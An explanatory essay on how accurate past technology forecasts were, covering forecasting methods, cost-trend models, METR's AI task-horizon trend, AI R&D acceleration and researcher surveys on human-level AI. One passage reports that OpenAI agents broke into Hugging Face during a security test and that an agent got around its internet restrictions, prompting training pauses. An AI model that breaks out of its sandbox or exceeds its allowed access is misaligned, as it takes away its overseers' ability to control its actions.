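If the forecasters put 90% on each forecast and 45% came true, their Brier score was 0.45. Saying 50% every time would have earned a better score of 0.25. Muehlhauser calls this hugely overconfident, and worse than untrained people typically do on general knowledge questions. He allows that the forecasters may have meant something weaker, in which case they were still overconfident, but less so.

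### Which methods did best?

Two studies from one consultancy, the Tauri Group (later Bryce Space and Technology), scored hundreds of forecasts to compare forecasting methods. The first, for the US Department of Defense, covered about 300 technology forecasts. Fye and colleagues published it in 2013 as *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Forecasts made with quantitative methods were more accurate than the rest, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. Fye and colleagues also reported that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

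Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts alone, including economic and demographic ones. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Her team managed to establish what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 was right if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By that standard 35% succeeded. Gordon and Helmer's report managed 11 out of 61, or 18%. (Her sample contains no forecasts that something would *not* happen, so the war panel's low probabilities played no part in this.)

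Mullins dropped 12 extreme misses before comparing methods. These are the results for the five methods with a reasonable number of forecasts:

| Method | Happened on time | Happened at all | Average error in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 49% | 67% | 5 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 42% | 69% | 7 years |
| Models | 38% | 59% | 5 years |
| Scenarios | 31% | 50% | 7 years |
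| Expert panels | 17% | 33% | 10 years |

The percentages in the middle column, calculated from her counts, conflict with the earlier finding about experts. Expert panels were worst at predicting *whether* something would happen, as well as when. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's report, and all the qualitative trend forecasts came from a single NASA document. The table may therefore reflect those documents more than the methods. A panel asked in 1964 to imagine breakthroughs was bound to fail more often than a United Nations demographer extending a curve. Quantitative methods did best in both studies, so that result is more believable than the rest of the ranking.

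Economic forecasts did worst, with 18% succeeding, compared with 41% of demographic forecasts and 37% of technology forecasts. Again, the effect of subject is hard to separate from the effect of method, because over half of the economic forecasts came from scenarios.

The average errors also understate how far off the forecasts were. Mullins could measure an error only for events that had happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in the comparison were about events that hadn't. When those are counted, the forecasters were clearly too optimistic. Her conclusion that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late holds only among the events that happened. For example, two-thirds of the events forecast by expert panels never happened, though those that did came an average of six years before the predicted date.

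### Did the forecasters beat guessing?

Mullins also reports that every method did better than an uninformed guess. Her guesser picks a date between 1 and 36 years ahead at random, for an event that is equally likely to happen in any year of a 59-year span. If the date is *t* years ahead, the allowed window is 1 + 0.6*t* years wide, and the chance of success is

$$\frac{1+0.6t}{59}$$

until the window runs past the edge of the span. Averaged over all the possible dates, this comes to 21%.

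Expert panels scored 17%, below the 21% for guessing, yet Mullins concluded that they beat guessing. The statistical test was for whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing. Expert panels weren't, and Mullins treated that as evidence that they were better. The other four methods in the table scored far enough above 21% to also pass a test for being significantly better than guessing.

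Her formula also undermines the result on lead times, because the window for a successful forecast grows with the lead time. A ten-year forecast has to hit a period of 7 years, and a thirty-year forecast a period of 19. So although success hardly varied with lead time, this doesn't show that forecasting 30 years ahead is no harder than forecasting ten.

| Lead time | Success rate | Chance for a random guess |
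|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 34% | 13–22% |
| Over 20 years | 37% | 23–38% |

The forecasters did nearly three times as well as her guesser at ten years, but only somewhat better, if at all, beyond twenty years. Measured this way, accuracy did fall over longer time horizons, in line with the earlier study.

But the random guesser has an unfair advantage, because the calculation assumes that the event will happen at some point. Only a third of the expert panels' events did. Someone who put random dates on those same events would have been right about 7% of the time, which makes the experts' 17% look quite good. There is no neutral way to choose between the two baselines, since picking events that will happen is part of a forecaster's job. Random guessing is too artificial to show whether the forecasters had skill. A better baseline would be a rule that someone could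 have followed at the time, like the 2% growth rate for population.

### One weapon, three verdicts

Gordon and Helmer's picture of the world in 1984 included soldiers with "light-weight rocket-type personnel armament". Mullins's researchers pointed out that the bazooka fits that description and appeared in 1942, 22 years before the forecast. They scored the forecast as a claim that such weapons would first appear in about 1984, an error of 42 years. It was one of the 12 extreme misses that Mullins removed from her comparison.

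A more lenient judge would count the forecast as correct, because it was about what armies would have in 1984, and they did have such weapons then. But it was worthless, because armies already had them in 1964.

The weapons panel's original list suggests a third reading. It describes cheap weapons firing silent plastic projectiles, lit by a match and launched singly or in groups. These weapons aren't bazookas, and no army had made anything like them standard equipment by 1984, so on this reading the forecast was wrong. This reading seems the fairest of the three, and it fits a caveat from Mullins's team, who write that they had probably misunderstood a forecast when the technology it predicted already existed in 1964.

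Whether a forecast counts as correct depends as much on the margin for error as on the wording. Mullins calculated that a random guess would succeed 8% of the time if the event had to come within 10% of the lead time, and 60% of the time if the margin were 100%. Two honest judges who chose different margins could therefore report very different success rates for the same document.

### Computers did better than machines that move things

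Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found much better results than Mullins did. They had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, and the experts rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than forecasts about technology with physical effects, such as weapons. Because the study came out two years before 2020, the experts had to judge some technologies that were still in development.

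Albright's panel found the same divide in forecasts made a generation earlier, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies. Three separate sets of judges reached this result, making it the most consistent one in these studies. An obvious explanation is that computing hardware got cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, which made many different products possible. If so, the successes are less independent than they look, because dozens of correct forecasts may rest on one trend that continued. Forecasters could also be right about cheap computing but wrong about how people would use it, as the automation panel was with its IQ machine.

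### Are famous futurists any good?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know whether people who speculate about the distant future are usually wrong. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Excluding ambiguous cases, Arb marked nearly half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions correct and about a quarter of Heinlein's. Karnofsky concluded in a 2022 essay that the track record of futurists seems "fine". The predictions were casual remarks about events decades away. Because the writers were famous for their fiction, they had not been selected for the accuracy of their predictions.

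The software engineer and blogger Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He checked predictions by well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Alvin Toffler and found that the great majority had failed. He argued that they tended to apply one or two big ideas to subjects they knew little about, and that people with detailed knowledge of a field did far better. Luu also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous.

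Karnofsky and Luu were partly answering different questions. Karnofsky was arguing against the view that long-range prediction is hopeless, and a writer who is right nearly half the time is useful evidence against that view. Luu was asking whether anyone should copy the futurists' methods, which only a much better record would justify. They also scored different people, so both could be right about the people they scored.

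Luu's complaint about generous scoring is harder to answer, because a success rate depends heavily on what the writer chose to predict. Someone who makes ten bold predictions that all fail can raise their score from zero to 50% by adding ten safe ones. The three novelists generally didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, so their calibration can't be checked either. Settling the argument would require a record of how likely well-informed people at the time thought each prediction was, which Muehlhauser also found missing for Kahn and Wiener.

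## How far can a measured technology trend be projected?

Extending a measured trend was the most successful method in both consultancy studies of old technology forecasts, but neither study gave planners a way to estimate the likely error of a new forecast. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated the expected error of forecasts of technology costs and checked it against historical data.

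Only some technologies have a clear cost trend. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about the same when Farmer and Lafond wrote as it did in 1890. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive in the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956. The cost of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, in 2013 dollars. A sceptic could reasonably ask why solar should keep getting cheaper while coal does not.

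### A forecast with a known error

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. That percentage was about 40% for transistors, 10% for solar modules and 2% for milk.

The usual way to project such a trend is to draw a straight line through the logarithms of past costs, which treats every departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift. Each year the cost changes by a steady average amount plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the shock left it:

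$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the drift and *n* is the shock, which has a standard deviation of *K*. To make a forecast, take today's cost and assume that it will keep changing at the average rate of the past *m* years. The expected squared error *τ* years ahead, measured in units of *K*, is then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right) \times \frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

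The first term in the brackets comes from shocks that add up, as in the square-root rule. The second comes from the forecaster having only estimated the drift, since a mistake in the yearly rate adds more to the forecast error with each year projected. The last fraction accounts for *K* also being an estimate, and it is close to 1 for a long record.

With a record of five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2 × (1 + 0.2) = 2.4 one year ahead and 2 × (10 + 20) = 60 ten years ahead. The square roots of these numbers give the typical size of the error:

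| Lead time | Typical error, 5-year record | Typical error, 33-year record | Typical error, endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 *K* | 1.05 *K* | 1 *K* |
| 10 years | 7.7 *K* | 3.7 *K* | 3.2 *K* |

A longer record halves the ten-year error but can't bring it below 3.2, because future shocks will still add up. Future shocks and a misestimated rate contribute equally to the error when the forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that point, the misestimated rate contributes more.

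For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes, with a drift of −0.10 and a *K* of 0.15. The central forecast is a fall to 37% of the starting price in ten years. The typical error is 0.56 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 1.75, so a price between 21% and 64% of the starting value would be within the typical error. For a forecast one year ahead, the typical error is about 17%.

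### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

A hindcast applies a forecasting method to past data and compares the forecasts with what happened. For their hindcast, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 cost records, many of them for chemicals, and kept the 53 that showed a statistically clear improvement. At each year in a record, they used only the previous five yearly changes to forecast the cost in every later year with data. This produced 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to 20 years.

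The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks in successive years are related, so an unusually good year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the next year. With a carry-over of 0.63, the model matched the errors at nearly every lead time. This raises the typical ten-year error for solar from a factor of 1.75 to about 2.1. They estimated a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

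The same method can compare two technologies. Farmer and Lafond imagine a competitor that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost has no trend. Solar's cost has to fall by two-thirds to match it, which would take 11 years at the average rate, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. A planner can use a probability like this more easily than a single predicted price.

The test was not fully independent. Farmer and Lafond chose the carry-over of 0.63 because it matched the errors, while the individual records gave about 0.25. They also used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which no forecaster at the time could have done, and this rule excluded nuclear power. They say that their basic results don't depend on which records they leave out. At lead times over 11 years, progress tended to be slower than forecast, but few records were long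 enough to test this, so the formula is better supported for ten years than for twenty.

Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable. The yearly *K* for transistors was twelve times that for milk. Projections of unusually steep trends are therefore likely to have larger errors than most.

### Competing laws and competing experts

Moore's law predicts cost from time alone. Under an older rule, Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared these and other proposed laws on nearly the same data as Farmer and Lafond. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, "but Moore's law is not far behind". Nagy and colleagues also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew in a straight line with lead time, by about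 2.5% per year, so the error itself grew faster at longer lead times. Farmer and Lafond say that the study used the temporary-departure model and its short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than their own.

A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount. This is expected if production grows at a steady rate, because production then doubles at regular intervals and both laws predict the same price curve. Their forecasts differ when production growth speeds up or slows down. If governments suddenly buy far more solar panels, Wright's law predicts that prices will fall sooner, while the forecast from Moore's law stays the same.

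Meng, Way, Verdolini and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested forecasts from both laws against forecasts by experts. For six energy technologies with earlier expert estimates, they made model forecasts from various past years, using only data available then, and compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019. The models did better overall, but both models and experts underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, probably because government policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector. In separate forecasts of the costs of ten technologies in 2030, the experts' ranges were usually narrower than the models'.

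Six technologies are a small sample, and CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a release from a research institute involved in the study, warns that their costs are correlated. A single surge in clean-energy investment could have made most of the forecasts wrong at once. Experts have also been too optimistic, with forecasts of American nuclear costs too low by about a factor of three for several decades, according to Farmer and Lafond. So a planner can't correct expert forecasts simply by assuming faster progress. Experts are more consistent in being overconfident than in the direction of their errors. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the true value too often falls outside the range that experts gave.

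### Projecting the task horizon

AI has no single price to track, and the closest equivalent is the task horizon, a measure introduced by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other researchers at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

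In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with more tasks. The rate of growth depended heavily on which years it included.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth over 3 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 48-fold | about 400,000-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 330-fold | about 250 million-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 5,000-fold | over 2 trillion-fold |

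Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model that Anthropic launched in early 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Ten years of growth at the slowest of these rates would take that to around 200 years of full-time work, and at the fastest to more than a billion years. METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, and nobody could time a person on a task of either length, so the measure would stop making sense long before the ten years were up.

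The fastest rate is based on only two years of data. If Farmer and Lafond's formula holds for AI, uncertainty about the rate would contribute 60% of the expected squared error in a three-year projection from those data, and over 80% in a ten-year one. Even the slowest rate, which multiplies the horizon by 3.6 each year, is faster than any they tested. The fastest of their 53 technologies, DNA sequencing, became about 2.3 times cheaper each year.

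Using the whole record would have given a poor forecast in 2025. Doubling every seven months from a one-hour horizon gives about three and a half hours a year later, but METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the range around that estimate was 5 to 66 hours, so even the low end was above the forecast. METR had noticed signs in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to four months, which implies about eight hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the four-month estimate "pretty speculative" because it relied on six data points, but it gave the better forecast. This is one outcome with a very wide range, but it shows that a longer record helps only while the rate stays much the same.

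### How solid is the METR trend?

The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but this hardly matters to a long projection, because it would move the date at which a model reached a given horizon by about three and a half months at the fastest growth rate, or eight months at the slowest.

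Changing the tasks had a larger effect. METR's new task set cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because early models scored lower on it and recent models scored higher. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

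A steady doubling time also assumes that each doubling is about equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily below and above that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth measured in those years may reflect the tasks more than the models. Growth since then took place in the harder range, so this can't explain it.

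METR's task suite has also become too easy for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it put a warning on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs both tasks that a model completes and tasks that it fails to estimate its horizon, and the suite had few tasks that Mythos Preview failed. When a test is too easy, progress can seem to stop, or a small gain can look enormous. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

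METR released an updated time horizon plot in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The plot includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Adding longer, more open-ended tasks makes the measure more relevant but makes new horizons harder to compare with old ones.

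### The rate itself can change

A second measure, which does not rely on METR's tasks alone, also shows the change of pace in 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The earlier rate was therefore about 8 points a year. A forecast that extended that rate from April 2024 to the end of 2025 would have been about 12 points too low, which equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

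Epoch identified this break with data up to December 2025. In the summer of 2024, a forecaster would have had only a few new models to examine and couldn't have distinguished a lasting change from a few months of unusually fast progress. The random walk allows for such periods but assumes that the average rate stays the same. Farmer and Lafond didn't model changes in the rate either, although some occurred in their data and contributed to the measured errors. They argue that such breaks in technology costs were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts. Assuming the same of AI would be optimistic, because its record covers only a few years and already includes one large change.

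### What could slow or stop the trend

AI progress depends on chips, electricity and money, and none of these can grow exponentially forever. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training and doubles its budget annually would need about $1 trillion a year after ten years. If progress depends on that growth in spending, it will slow when investors or power companies can no longer meet the demand.

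The limit may arrive sooner for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it makes up a small share of all computing, but once the share is large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the total budget. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the faster pace will end in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

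The past trend can't show where the ceiling is, because growth that will eventually level off looks almost exactly exponential at first. METR therefore doesn't fit a levelling-off curve to its time-horizon data, as tiny changes in the early data would move the predicted ceiling enormously. It sees no sign of a slowdown so far, which is evidence about the next year or two but very little evidence about the next ten.

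Developers can also decide to pause the work behind a trend. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions, and the company paused other training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

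Short pauses make little difference to a long projection. If horizons double every 89 days, a two-week delay lowers the horizon on any later date by about 10%. A year's halt would divide it by 17, or by 3.6 at the slowest rate. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed major training runs in July, August to September, and September to October, so its pause didn't stop it from building new models.

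A long halt by all the leading companies would break the trend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia disagreed. Nobody can get the probability of such an agreement from a graph of past scores. In the random-walk model, shocks are unrelated to how far a technology has already advanced, but these companies paused because their models had become capable enough to cause harm, so further progress may give people more reason to stop it.

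### AI that speeds up AI research

The opposite kind of break would happen if AI sped up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for this, using internal data that included results from unreleased models (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but said this figure was very uncertain.

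The evidence for the speed-up is weaker than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later increase. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that progress has accelerated but concedes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

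The projection then depends on whether the speed-up compounds, which a single measurement can't show. Suppose AI lets a company make a year's progress in six months, the resulting models let it make the next year's worth in three, and so on. The total time is 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, so unlimited progress would fit into a single year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. If the speed-up instead stays at a factor of two, ten years would bring twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

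### From a score to its consequences

A correct forecast of METR's next time horizon could still lead to wrong predictions about what AI will do at work. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job for a day. The human times it uses to measure task length are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project, and its tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

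METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half of METR's 12-hour tasks. Months later, agents doing OpenAI's own research had a similar success rate on much shorter tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Their success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

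Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data like these to argue that extrapolating METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do on real work, and that the gap is growing. He has a strong case that the trend overstates AI's ability, but a weaker one that the gap is growing. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so after seven months they did better on tasks twice as long. That is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019, though researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Naam's comparison covers June to October and uses an 80% success rate, and on that measure he found much slower growth than the projections.

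Even a real gain in individual productivity may have a much smaller effect on a company. In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered those answers very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

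## What do past predictions of human-level AI show?

METR's graph does not mark a threshold for human-level AI. People who want to know when AI will reach that level have mostly asked AI researchers, who have been giving their opinions on the question since the 1950s.

### Ten years, then twenty

Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, made four predictions at a meeting of operations researchers in 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints them. The most famous was that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. In 1968 the best chess programs still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.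 Mullins's margin of 30% of the lead time would have extended the deadline to 1970.

Simon also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem by 1967. In 1996, a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, but a human had thought of the conjecture.

In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work" that a man can do. In 1985 no machine could clean a house or hold a sensible conversation.

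Simon never conceded that the 1957 predictions had failed. In an email exchange about the origin of the chess prediction, he called the set of predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He said he would make the same predictions again for the same reasons.

People quote Simon because he was so wrong, which makes him a poor guide to what his colleagues thought. In 1972 Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most of them expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more. Their earliest date, 2022, looks much better than Simon's 1985. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows more generally that people who predict AI in public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys.

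### Always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, had commissioned the collection. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like past predictions that had failed.

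The comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the error to a spreadsheet that Armstrong and Sotala had built and read in different ways. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because they had published their data. Her correction removes one piece of evidence that experts are no better than non-experts at predicting AI, but it doesn't show that they are better.

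The cluster at 15 to 25 years depends on how one reads some vague statements. Armstrong and Sotala gave each statement a single median date, but someone who says "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" has told us only that they think AI by 2050 is less likely than not. AI Impacts (2015) therefore recorded an earliest and a latest bound where it could. The database also appears to count Michie's whole survey as one prediction, with the same weight as one person's remark.

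AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a predictor's age and the predicted wait for human-level AI. This is evidence against another popular suspicion, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, because older people would then expect it sooner.

A forecaster can keep predicting that human-level AI is about 20 years away without contradicting herself. If she thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year, she will always give it an even chance of arriving within the next 20 years. By her estimate, there is only a one in eight chance that AI won't arrive within 60 years. If it still hasn't arrived by then, she should start to suspect that 3.4% was too high.

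Later surveys did find differences between groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of 170 people in 2012 and 2013, whose median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. But 72 were attending a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers. The AGI groups gave the earliest dates. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh put the question to AI and robotics researchers and to readers of an online article about a poker-playing program. The readers' median was 2039, and the researchers' medians were in the 2060s. People who believe AGI is close are more likely to work on it or read about it, so these gaps may have little to do with who knows more.

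### Four surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading venues. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences, and the later ones covered five conferences and a journal. The dates in the table are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
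|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The first date is for "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that science would continue without major disruption.

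A response rate of 10–20% is normal for a survey of this size, but it can bias the results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says its precautions included paying respondents and sending an invitation that didn't mention risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner, so correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old.

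Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but she argues that governments have to act on some guess about AI and that the guesses of thousands of researchers are better than most.

### One question asked two ways

The forecasts in the last two columns of the table are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 56 years later in the 2024 survey and over a century later in the 2022 survey.

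AI Impacts assigned respondents to one question or the other at random, so the gap isn't due to different kinds of people answering. It says the reason is unclear, but one possible reason is question order. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and about which job would be automated last. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

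Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. People given fixed years tend to give answers that imply later dates.

AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found where the average crossed 50%. The headline date can therefore depend on years nobody was asked about. Suppose a respondent gives 9%, 16% and 30% for 10, 20 and 40 years. A curve through those points reaches 50% after about 78 years, although the respondent gave no estimate beyond 40 years.

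AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later reanalysed the 2023 survey by pooling the answers about tasks and occupations. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the researchers' answers much more closely than the single year 2047 does.

### Some of the 2016 forecasts have come due

Nobody can score the predicted dates for human-level AI yet. But *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, also contains forecasts for 32 narrower milestones. Eight of them follow, each with the approximate year by which the median answer gave a 50% chance of success.

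| Milestone | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Yes, roughly. The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | No |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | Not quite. AlphaStar beat 99.8% of players in 2019, without using video |
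| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | No |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | Yes, by about 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Yes, by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Yes, by about 2025 |

Seven of these dates have passed. Three of the seven events happened on time, or four if StarCraft is judged generously. That is about what we would expect if each event had an even chance of happening by its date, but seven examples are too few to show that the forecasts were well calibrated.

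Individual forecasts were wrong by large margins, some too early and others too late. Researchers expected robots to fold laundry decades before AI could match the best mathematics students, but AI matched the students first. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam mathematics competition, where the best human score was 90. This is the company's own result, but even if the score needs some correction, the mathematics forecast was about 25 years too late.

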